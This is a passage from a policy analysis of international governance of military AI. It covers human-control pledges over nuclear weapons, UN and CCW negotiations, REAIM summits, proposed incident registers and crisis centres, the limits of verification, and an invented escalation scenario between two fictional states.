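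CounterPunch's *Is Artificial Intelligence in Charge of Nuclear Weapons?* (2026) quotes the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as calling the UN resolution "a major steppingstone" because it draws attention to how AI could cause escalation during the decision process. The resolution's text supports this reading, since the Assembly expresses concern about shorter response times, misleading outputs and automation bias, none of which the Biden-Xi statement mentions.

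### Whether an unverifiable pledge is worth anything

No outsider can check whether a government keeps its promise, because even an inspector who saw a human at every console would not learn how often those people overruled the software. Critics can also argue that leaders give up nothing by making the promise, since few of them want to let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might automate its response anyway, as some players did in Schneider's wargames. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) also describes the UN resolution as limited by rivalry and uneven commitments among states.

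The case for the pledge is that it affects a state's own engineers and officers even if rivals do not believe it. A requirement for human control can go into a contract for a new command system, and an officer can cite it when objecting to a plan. The US Congress gave the pledge some legal weight in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, which made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congressional committees can hold the Pentagon to that policy, though it covers carrying out the decision and not the warning of an attack.

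China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first is a useful comparison. Nobody can verify it, and American planners have generally refused to rely on it. Yet for decades China stored most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which fits a plan to retaliate slowly rather than strike first. The promise may have shaped the force, or it may have been easy to make because the force was small and technically limited. Either way, foreign governments learned more from how China stored its warheads than from the promise.

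The critics are mostly right about launch authority. Leaders would probably keep the decision without any pledge, and the American promise may have survived the change from Biden to Trump simply because the United States gives up so little by making it. Governments would give up more by promising human checks in warning and planning, since these take time that armed forces hope to save with AI. Such a promise could therefore do more to change what armed forces build, if governments said what the checks were.

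### Putting the pledge into practice

Officials from the five recognised nuclear powers have met periodically since 2009, and in 2015 the five published a joint glossary of nuclear terms, in work led by China. They could add entries for "human control", "informing" and "decision to use". Russia would have a reason to take part, because it has complained about undefined terms. The five would also have to specify which software counts as AI, because warning systems have relied on automatic processing since the Cold War. A practical definition might cover any program that learned its rules from data and whose output reaches a warning crew or a leader.

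In resolution 80/23 the Assembly asks states to go further and publish how they put human control into practice, "without prejudice to national security". A government could declare, for example, that:

- warning crews can always see each sensor's own reading
- a named officer is responsible for what a summary leaves out
- every list of options includes waiting
- no AI system has a connection through which it could send a launch order.

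None of these declarations would help an enemy plan an attack. The United States already tells the public that no single officer can launch a nuclear missile, and disclosing the rule does not weaken it. A declared waiting period would be more sensitive, because an attacker could try to strike during it.

Governments also need to find out whether their human checks work. In an exercise, testers could give a warning crew a false assessment from the software and record whether the crew rejects it. They would have to mix in correct assessments, or the crew could pass by rejecting everything. If crews caught the error in all 30 independent tests, the testers could be 95% confident that crews would miss fewer than about 10% of such errors. That is rather weak assurance for a nuclear alarm, but better than assuming that a person at a console will notice. Each state could run the tests privately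 and share only the method. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican diplomat, gave a good reason for such tests when he said that governments now have to keep track of how their own complex systems behave as well as interpret other countries' intentions (Karim, 2026, *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*).

In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found that the major nuclear-armed states were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice. The American-Chinese AI dialogue may begin to change that if, as Bessent expected, it covers human judgment in command. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five powers' views, proposes both bilateral and multilateral steps. Two countries can talk more frankly than a larger group, but a promise between the United States and China would not reassure either of them about Russia.

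Talks among all five would begin in a tense atmosphere. In the speech explaining their vote on resolution 80/23, the United States, Britain and France accused one nuclear-weapon state of an "opaque build-up" and another of dangerous rhetoric in support of a war of aggression, plainly meaning China and Russia. Technical officials could still start with definitions and test methods, which they could discuss without revealing the size of an arsenal or the details of a war plan.

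The five-power format also leaves out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control", and Pakistan has urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026) finds the same basic conviction in India's statement and the UN resolution, on which India abstained. India and Pakistan could therefore exchange their own declarations without waiting for the five powers. They have more reason than most to do so, because a missile takes only minutes to fly between them.

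## United Nations bodies and the summits on military AI

All nine nuclear-armed states belong to the United Nations, so its bodies can include the four that the five-power talks leave out. Six UN bodies or forums have the clearest claim to deal with military AI. Most software for judging threats does not fire weapons, so the last column of the table shows whether each body or forum can deal with decision-support systems as well as weapons.

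| Body | Mandate | How it decides | Reach over decision-support systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly's First Committee | Disarmament and international security; all 193 UN members take part | Majority vote; resolutions do not bind states | Full, but only to discuss and recommend |
| Security Council | Threats to international peace | Nine of 15 votes and no veto by a permanent member; can bind every UN member | Full, if it sees a threat to peace |
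| Secretary-General | Reports to the Assembly and can alert the Council to threats | Own judgment, or at the Assembly's request | Can report and mediate but cannot demand data |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 states that negotiate disarmament treaties | Consensus, even on its yearly programme | Possible under its agenda item on preventing nuclear war |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately | Consensus among 128 parties | Almost none |
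| UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) | Research and advice | No votes by states on its findings | Can study it but has no authority |

The First Committee is the easiest place to raise a new subject. According to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), the Assembly assigns the committee the agenda items on disarmament and security. The committee then sends draft resolutions back to the Assembly for a final vote by the same 193 states.

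The Security Council has far more power but has mostly just debated AI. It held an open debate in September 2025 under its general agenda item on international peace and security (United Nations recording, 2025). The American delegate there rejected any centralised control of AI by international bodies.

The Conference on Disarmament last completed a treaty text in 1996, for the nuclear test ban. India blocked consensus, so Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. According to the Swiss Mission in Geneva's *Disarmament and non-proliferation*, the Conference has been deadlocked for many years.

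### The weapons convention's 2026 review conference

The CCW dates from 1980 and bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had fielded them widely. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks on autonomous weapons from informal expert meetings in 2014 to a formal expert group that the parties set up in 2016.

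On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, its chair told delegates (United Nations transcript). The report contained draft elements of an agreement. By then, more than 70 states, including 66 CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In August the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had said that the November review conference offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

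Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch treaty negotiations and wanted to finish them within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian. But in practice any one of the 128 parties can block a decision. If each had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a text, consensus would fail about 72% of the time (1 − 0.99¹²⁸).

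Delegates in Geneva already knew which states were likely to object to a treaty on autonomous weapons. Russia disrupted the first day with a dispute over observers' rights, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. Russia argued that the existing law of war governs these weapons. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

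*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the dispute over wording through the week's drafts. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but quotes the drafts closely enough for readers to judge the wording. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began with the support of a clear majority. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday night the protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30.

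The conference, which ended on 21 November, gave the expert group until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and put off deciding whether that instrument would be binding.

Switzerland, which presided over the talks, called the result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed only to talk, "for the 14th year".

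Both judgments find some support in the group's earlier mandates, which GGE on LAWS (2022) and United Nations (2025) reproduce.

| Year of decision | The expert group's task |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

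The experts' task has become more definite, moving from measures to elements to an instrument. This is modest progress, because they now have to write a whole document. But they were already asked to "elaborate" in 2021, and any party can still block the outcome in 2028.

Supporters could try to get around the veto. Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties, currently 65, can call a negotiating conference. The 66 parties that said they were ready to negotiate would be just enough, but some of them may have meant negotiations that included Russia and the United States. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus, so Russia could still claim a veto.

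A treaty outside the CCW would avoid this problem, as the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines did. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might protect many civilians, but it would do little in a crisis between those three countries.

### Why the talks miss threat assessment

Even a binding protocol would probably not affect most threat assessment. The expert group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, and a system must do all three to fit that description.

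A drone that finds and attacks a radar by itself would fall under this definition. Maven would not if it only suggested targets and officers approved the strikes. The definition also excludes a program that classifies missile tracks and a chatbot that misidentifies a ship's cargo, because neither attacks anything, though either could lead a government to raise its estimate of the chance of attack. The narrow definition helps the negotiators, who would struggle even more to agree on rules for every military use of software. It also means that an agreement in 2028 would not settle how AI may be used to warn of an attack.

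### The General Assembly's resolutions

The General Assembly deals with the two subjects in separate resolutions. Austria leads the one on autonomous weapons. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it, while China, India and Israel were among 15 states that abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots* (2024). In 2025 the First Committee approved a new version by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots. Support rose again in autumn 2026, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These votes could not stop Russia from blocking a treaty mandate in Geneva a few weeks later.

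The Netherlands and South Korea lead a broader resolution on AI in the military domain, which bears much more directly on crisis stability. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* summarises the first version, from 2024, which lists an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. The First Committee approved the resolution by 165 votes to 2, with North Korea and Russia against.

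The Netherlands introduced the resolution in 2025 with 63 co-sponsors, according to a United Nations transcript. The Assembly adopted it that December by 167 votes to 5, with the United States now among the opponents (United Nations). Support remained broad despite the American change of position, but the two countries with the largest nuclear arsenals, Russia and the United States, now both opposed the resolution.

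The 2024 resolution also asked the Secretary-General to gather governments' views, especially on uses of military AI other than autonomous weapons, and his 2025 report collected them. Such a report can show where governments agree, but governments choose what to tell him, and he has no power to inspect their warning systems.

The Assembly then arranged three days of exchanges in Geneva in 2026, as Klare reports. A UN meeting day usually has two three-hour sessions, so three days provide 18 hours. If all 193 members spoke for five minutes each, their statements would take about 16 of those hours. That is enough time to hear positions, but not to work through a false alarm or compare test methods.

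### The scientific panel and military AI

The UN also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly established in August 2025. Their founding resolution appears to limit both to non-military uses. In November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reports that the draft supports the panel and the dialogue, and Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) notes that it also excludes military uses.

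The committee was split, with 79 countries in favour of the draft, 57 against and 47 abstaining. The United States and the European Union had both objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Leaving out weapons and warning systems clearly does not guarantee agreement. Excluding these subjects from the panel's work still lets scientists from rival countries work together without being asked about secret programmes, but it means that no comparable UN panel reviews the evidence on military AI.

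### UNIDIR's centre

UNIDIR partly fills that gap. In summer 2026 it established a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said that AI was spreading into early warning and intelligence gathering, and that it was hard to tell when people were "really losing control".

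The institute planned to launch a forum on military AI for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners on 22 October 2026. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. A second project is meant to produce voluntary guidelines for companies, and a third concerns armed groups that misuse AI. The company guidelines may be the most useful of the three for threat assessment, because suppliers such as Palantir decide how a system displays old photographs or doubtful sources long before an officer sees them.

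Funding from all five nuclear powers is encouraging, given that two of them opposed the Assembly's broad resolution. But paying for research commits a government to very little. UNIDIR also depends heavily on voluntary contributions, so it may hesitate to publish findings that embarrass a donor. It could reduce this risk by agreeing on publication rules before each study begins and having reviewers from non-donor countries check the results.

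### The summits and the 2023 declaration

Governments have also worked outside the UN, at summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The hosts lead the drafting and each government decides whether to endorse the text, so no government has a veto. During the first summit, in 2023, the United States issued its own political declaration on military AI and autonomy, and it published a revised version that November.

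| Text | Date | Endorsed by | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, *Call to Action* | February 2023 | About 60 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| US political declaration | February 2023, revised in November | More than 50 states | China, Russia, India, Pakistan |
| Seoul, *Blueprint for Action* | September 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States | China, Russia |
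| A Coruña, *Pathways to Action* | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | United States, China |

None of the four texts is legally binding. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project commissioned by UNIDIR, lists Britain, Canada, all EU members, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the endorsers of the American declaration. It interprets the American refusal to sign in A Coruña as a sign that the Trump administration puts less weight on multilateral agreements. China's refusals came earlier, so this shift explains only part of the decline.

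The American declaration covers more than the CCW talks because it treats decision-support systems as military AI. It calls for senior officials to oversee high-consequence uses, for testing throughout a system's life, and for training that reduces automation bias. It also calls for methods, data sources and documentation that are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". The first version promised human control over nuclear weapons, but the November revision removed that promise.

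These rules apply directly to the false report about the Chinese ship. An auditable tool would have let officers trace the claim about nuclear components back to its sources before aircraft took off. But the United States had written the declaration, and in 2026 its forces and intelligence agencies reportedly still had no single standard for checking AI-generated information. Endorsing the rules evidently did not ensure that every command applied them. The declaration provides for no inspectors, and "relevant defense personnel" means a state's own staff, so rivals learn the results of an audit only if the state shares them.

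The endorsing states could improve it without a new text by telling one another each year how they test software that contributes to warnings or intelligence reports. Future summits could invite China and Russia to hear these accounts even if neither signs anything. Hosts who want the major powers to attend may have to accept a weaker final statement, or none.

### The smallest change each body would need

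The First Committee already has the necessary mandate. Its next resolution on military AI could name early warning and threat assessment as subjects for further exchanges in Geneva, and neither the United States nor Russia could veto that wording. Governments could answer a few questions in writing beforehand, such as whether warning crews can always see each sensor's own reading, to leave more of the three days in Geneva for discussion.

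The Secretary-General can bring a threat to the Security Council's attention under Article 99 of the UN Charter, but has few AI specialists to call on. Since the late 1980s, the Secretary-General has been able to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use with experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance. UN inspectors used this arrangement in Syria in 2013, after the government let them in. The General Assembly could ask for a similar list of specialists in warning and targeting software, but an inquiry into AI would also need the host government's consent.

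The smallest step the Security Council could take would be a standing request that the Secretary-General brief it within a week of any serious incident in which AI may have misjudged a threat. Requests for briefings generally count as procedural, so this one would need only nine votes and could not be vetoed. Any permanent member could, however, veto an order to hand over system logs.

The Conference on Disarmament could set up a discussion group on AI and early warning without amending its agenda. The decision would still need consensus, which is unlikely because the diplomats there have often failed to agree on a yearly programme.

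The CCW's parties could ask their expert group to examine software that chooses targets for a human to approve. The group's work would then cover targeting platforms like Maven, but not nuclear warning systems, because the convention applies only to conventional weapons. The change would also reopen a mandate that took all night to negotiate. Treaty supporters have good reason not to reopen it, since they would risk losing what they gained in November.

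A majority of the Assembly could lift the scientific panel's restriction to non-military AI, but this would risk drawing the panel's members into disputes over secret programmes. Under its current restriction, the panel could still review how often doctors and pilots wrongly trust or ignore automated alarms. This would be civilian research, but armed forces could use it because they also have to decide whether to believe such alarms.

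UNIDIR needs a dedicated programme but no change of mandate. It could use its new forum to test how retired warning officers from the five countries that fund the centre respond to false software assessments, much as each government could test its own crews. The five governments would have to send people who know how their real systems work, but would not have to reveal that information.

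## Proposals for new institutions and the case against them

No UN body has the power to inspect a warning system or the job of explaining one army's movements to another during a crisis. Researchers and governments have proposed institutions that might help: an inspection agency, a crisis centre, a confidential register of incidents, a scientific panel and a shared system for forecasting conflict. Some of these proposals barely address how armed forces judge threats.

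### An inspection agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. In mid-2023 academics, companies and political leaders, including the UN Secretary-General, suggested a similar agency for AI, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises a more specific proposal that Robinson made in 2025. Under this proposal, the UN would convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, the United States and China would start talks at once, and a first version would exist by 2028.

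Such an agency would probably ask governments to declare their large data centres and training runs, and then check the declarations. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on its inspections, which gives some idea of the cost. The proposals mainly concern the most powerful civilian models, so they would cover military threat assessment only by accident. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inspections of military sites, and rates them as highly feasible within two to four years if governments have the political will. But those inspectors would be looking for new weapons in factories, so their work would not cover warning centres.

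The IAEA is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Its inspectors do not visit American or Russian missile bases, because the five recognised nuclear powers open only civilian sites of their own choosing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that other states accepted inspections in exchange for civilian nuclear technology. An AI agency might offer chips or models in return for access to civilian laboratories. It would have nothing comparable to offer for access to a warning centre, since no nuclear power would take its warning software from an international agency.

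### A crisis centre

A multilateral crisis centre would bear directly on threat assessment because its staff would answer questions about alarms and troop movements. Duty officers from several nuclear-armed states would work in one building, each with a line to their own capital. The centre would have no power over its members and only the data they sent it. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so keeping an officer from each of the nine nuclear-armed states on duty would take about 45. At $200,000 each, these staff would cost about $9 million a year.

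The closest precedent is the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna, which runs a 24-hour situation room but deals with conventional forces and field missions. A nuclear version would have trouble with its membership. India might not want Chinese officers to know that it was questioning Pakistan, though separate lines between pairs of states inside one building would solve that problem. It is also hard to imagine Israel or North Korea joining at all.

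The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) argues for updating existing tools before negotiating new frameworks, which may take years. It recommends that states test their hotlines regularly, add AI incidents to their crisis procedures and give notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing forum between the two countries, drawing on the US-China maritime consultations that began in 1998. They find that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

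### A confidential register of incidents

In 2023 the Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), whose members include Michael Horowitz, Kenneth Payne and Denise Garcia. Its *Responsible by Design* (2025) recommends an international network of experts, run from a central hub, that would keep a repository of military AI incidents. The Commission also wants a legally binding agreement to prevent such incidents, which is close to what Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021. The repository could cover false alarms, because the Commission's priorities include intelligence, surveillance and decision support.

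States setting up a register of incidents in warning systems would first have to agree on what to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that no consensus definition of an AI incident existed in July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses. The register would also need to include near misses, since every nuclear false alarm so far has been one.

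The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, already runs a public monitor based on press reports. One entry, *French Defense Firms Expand AI-Powered Autonomous Military Systems* (2026), classes the French programmes as a "hazard" because they could plausibly cause harm later. Such a monitor can pick up the strike on Minab but will miss an alarm that a night crew cancels and never mentions to a journalist. States need confidentiality to report such alarms. CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, writing about civilian AI, suggests "reports confidential, lessons public" as the default.

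Since the early 1980s, governments have shared reports of unusual events at nuclear power plants in much this way, through a restricted system that the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency run jointly. In American aviation, NASA collects pilots' confidential reports because pilots did not trust the regulator, which could punish them. A military register would likewise need a host that cannot punish anyone. It would also need reports from inside each armed force, and *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes an American proposal that combines incident reporting with protection for people who disclose problems.

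Pooling reports helps most with rare faults. If a fault appears about once every ten years in each country that uses a program, ten countries together will see it about once a year. The American and Chinese armed forces do not buy the same programs, but their engineers could make the same kind of mistake, such as letting exercise data into a live display.

### A scientific panel

The UN's scientific panel on AI is not allowed to study military uses, so GC REAIM supports a similar panel to study them. Its members would be independent experts from different regions, working mostly from published research, and its only power would be to issue reports. The best-known precedent is the UN's climate panel, which costs under about 10 million Swiss francs a year because its scientists work unpaid.

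A panel could cover threat assessment without seeing anyone's secrets. For *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior American security officials and experts, none of whom expressed confidence that they could predict AI's effects. The paper describes a hypothetical in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's progress. Sanchez, by contrast, expects no threat to missile submarines for decades. A government choosing between these views now relies on its own advisers, who may have a submarine programme to defend. Pruet and colleagues also think that AI laboratories should inform governments as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War, and a panel could compare what rival laboratories tell it.

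The declaration from the 2026 A Coruña summit, published by the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, "takes note" of the Commission's recommendations, a diplomatic phrase that creates no commitments. The remit of UNIDIR's new centre already includes crisis management and command and control, so it could host a panel without waiting for a new organisation.

### Shared conflict warning

De Agostini and Giovanardi (March 2025), in *AI and Global Security*, asked the G7 to invest in AI that forecasts conflict and supports diplomacy. They also want better data sharing and closer cooperation between governments, companies and civil society. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *AI can predict war. But will we act in time?*, they recommend mixed teams of technologists and diplomats to turn forecasts into action, because warnings are harder to act on than to get.

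The proposal covers threat assessment over weeks or months, not missile warning. East African governments have run a regional system since the early 2000s that tracks cattle raids and other cross-border violence, and it shows that neighbours can share such data when none of them is the main suspect. A G7 forecast about Russia or China would be different because every member is on the same side, and Moscow would probably read it as an accusation.

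There is little evidence that AI forecasts of conflict are accurate. Tech and Social Cohesion relays the claim that the American company Rhombus forecast Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. Judging the company's accuracy would require knowing how many other invasions it had forecast at 80%, and how many of those happened. Accurate forecasts could give diplomats time to act.

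### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. First, AI should do what people want, and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Second, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Third, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. Fourth, AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

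The announcement does not mention armed forces, so the Compact as planned does not cover military threat assessment. It could still help indirectly, because six nuclear-armed states belong to the G20, and a duty on companies to report incidents quickly would give governments information to pass on through the US-China channel.

*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes the wider problem that talks on civilian AI exclude military uses, while the weapons talks in Geneva and the REAIM summits cover only military ones. Yet armed forces reportedly run civilian language models inside their own systems. A model could pass every check under the Compact and then be used in a warning centre without further outside testing.

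### What inspectors could check

A 1987 treaty banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* explains how nuclear inspectors told them apart by their neutron emissions, which differed because the missiles carried different warheads. No instrument can measure the judgment of an AI model in this way, and researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

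*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA checks whether a state's declarations are both correct and complete. For military software, inspectors could sometimes establish that a declared system is what its owner says it is, but hardly ever that the owner has no other system. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. An engineer can copy it in minutes or change its behaviour with a little extra training.

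Hardware is easier to find than software, but mostly when it is used on a much larger scale than a military warning program might need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that the largest training runs could use 5 gigawatts of power by 2030, which nobody could hide. A warning program might run on a single server drawing 10 kilowatts, or 1/500,000 as much.

| What to check | How | What inspectors could miss |
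|---|---|---|
| Procedures | Read the manuals and watch an exercise | What crews do when they are frightened |
| Test records | Repeat a sample of the tests on the declared model | Failed tests that nobody recorded, or a different model in service |
| Hardware | Count chips and measure power use at large sites | A few servers in an ordinary building |
| Communications links | Trace the cables from the AI system and confirm that none leads to the launch network | A link at an undeclared site, or one that engineers add later |
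| Judgment in a real crisis | No reliable method | Nearly everything that matters |

Even the feasible checks could expose secrets. Someone who watches a program sort missile tracks learns how to fool it. Between 1996 and 2002, American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on a similar problem with warheads. They developed instruments that measured an object inside a sealed container and showed only a green or red light, so the inspector never saw the design. A sealed test of a warning program could likewise report only whether the program passed. This would protect the program's secrets but, like any shared test, would not show which program the armed forces actually used.

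### The case for building nothing

Sceptics can point out that deterrence held through the false alarms of the Cold War, with worse computers than today's and no international agency involved. They can also argue that a government has the strongest reason to test its warning system well, because it may lose its capital if the system fails, and that no international inspector will care as much. Some strategists extend the argument to AI itself. Hendrycks and colleagues, whom *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites, describe a balance in which any state that sought dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. On this view, deterrence would restrain states, and an agency would only monitor them.

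Rivals will also withhold the most important information. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) describes regional consultations in which officials planned the purchase of three hypothetical military AI systems and voted for the safeguards they valued most. Independent outside review got a low share of the votes for all three systems, and almost none in the Middle East. The officials worried about confidentiality even when choosing reviewers for their own purchases, so they would be unlikely to worry less about inspectors from an enemy. ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* adds that the United States and China are sidelining multilateral efforts, and that military AI is far more opaque than nuclear weapons were.

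Universal bodies are slow. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have gone on since 2014, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the speed of AI development as a common criticism of an IAEA for AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) argues that there is no political will to create such an agency and notes that the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact did not mention one.

A weak institution can also do harm. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Governments that trusted the treaty were less safe than those that did not. An international certificate for a warning program could do similar damage by giving a tired officer in a command post one more reason not to question the program's output.

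### Where the sceptics are right, and where they are not

The argument from deterrence assumes that leaders can tell whether an attack has begun. If they wrongly believe that missiles are already on the way, deterrence gives them no reason to hold back. Sabotage would make such a mistake more likely, because a state whose computers were failing could not be sure that only its AI project was the target.

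National testing is necessary, but a state can test only its own program. Its engineers can run the program on recordings of exercises and past alarms, but they cannot find out how a rival's program will respond to the moves their own recommends. Two programs could therefore pass every national test and still escalate a crisis towards war through their responses to each other.

Rivals do share some information. UNIDIR's participants were cool towards outside reviewers but showed interest in hotlines, exchanging incident reports and joint investigations. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), experts from the five recognised nuclear powers took part in a dialogue on nuclear risks from January 2022 to December 2024, which means it continued through nearly three years of war in Ukraine. The experts were not negotiators, and talking is easier than disclosure. Still, an officer who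 has to decide whether an alarm is real would gain more from a plain statement of what the rival's forces are doing, and why, than from the rival's source code, which the officer does not need.

The objection that institutions are too slow is correct for anything that has to happen within minutes. But a register or a panel works between crises, when a delay of months is tolerable. Garcia, in *AI in military decision-making*, argues for permanent institutions partly because they would let states learn from experience. UNIDIR's participants similarly complained that at the REAIM summits, officials change posts and nobody keeps the institutional memory.

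The sceptics are right that an inspection agency for warning software would give false reassurance. It could not check what it would appear to guarantee, so it is better not to build one. A crisis centre or a register makes no such guarantee, provided that it never certifies a system as safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* is compatible with this view. It calls for much more work on arms control, but accepts that it may be too early for formal limits and suggests confidence-building measures in the meantime.

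### The first hour of an invented crisis

In this invented crisis, two nuclear-armed neighbours, Arden and Belmark, are disputing fishing grounds. Both belong to the UN, and their armies have a hotline, but they have no agreement on uncrewed vessels.

| Minute | What happens | Which existing body could act |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An uncrewed Arden patrol vessel loses its satellite link, holds its course in the dark and sinks a Belmark navy supply ship. | None |
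| 3 | The ship's emergency beacon floats free and starts transmitting. | Cospas-Sarsat, the international satellite rescue network, sends the position to Belmark's rescue centre. It does not know the cause. |
| 6 | Two more Arden vessels turn towards the spot, because their software tells them to look for a lost companion. Belmark's AI system reports a coordinated attack. | None |
| 10 | Belmark sends its mobile missile launchers out of their garrisons. | None |
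| 14 | Arden knows only that its vessel has gone silent. Its AI system sees the launchers and reports that Belmark has destroyed the vessel and is preparing to strike. | None |
| 18 | Belmark's director of operations calls on the hotline. Arden's duty officer truthfully denies knowing of any sinking, and Belmark's director assumes that this is a lie. | The hotline works, but neither officer has the facts. |
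| 30 | News of the sinking reaches New York. | The UN's crisis centre, which has staff on duty all night, can alert the Secretary-General, who can phone both leaders and ask them to wait. |
| 40 | Arden's engineers find the lost link in the vessel's last transmission. | None can confirm it. |
| 48 | Arden admits the fault over the hotline, stops its other two vessels and switches on their lights. | The hotline |
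| 60 | Belmark's radar shows both vessels stationary, and its officers cancel the attack warning. The launchers stay out. | Security Council members begin to discuss a meeting. |

The dangerous stretch runs from minute 6 to minute 18, when each system treats the other side's reaction as fresh evidence of an attack. Suppose that Arden's officers put the chance of an attack at 10% after losing their vessel. Their software assumes that Belmark would disperse its launchers 80% of the time before an attack and 10% of the time otherwise. Seeing the launchers therefore multiplies the odds by eight, and the chance of an attack rises to

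(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = about 47%.

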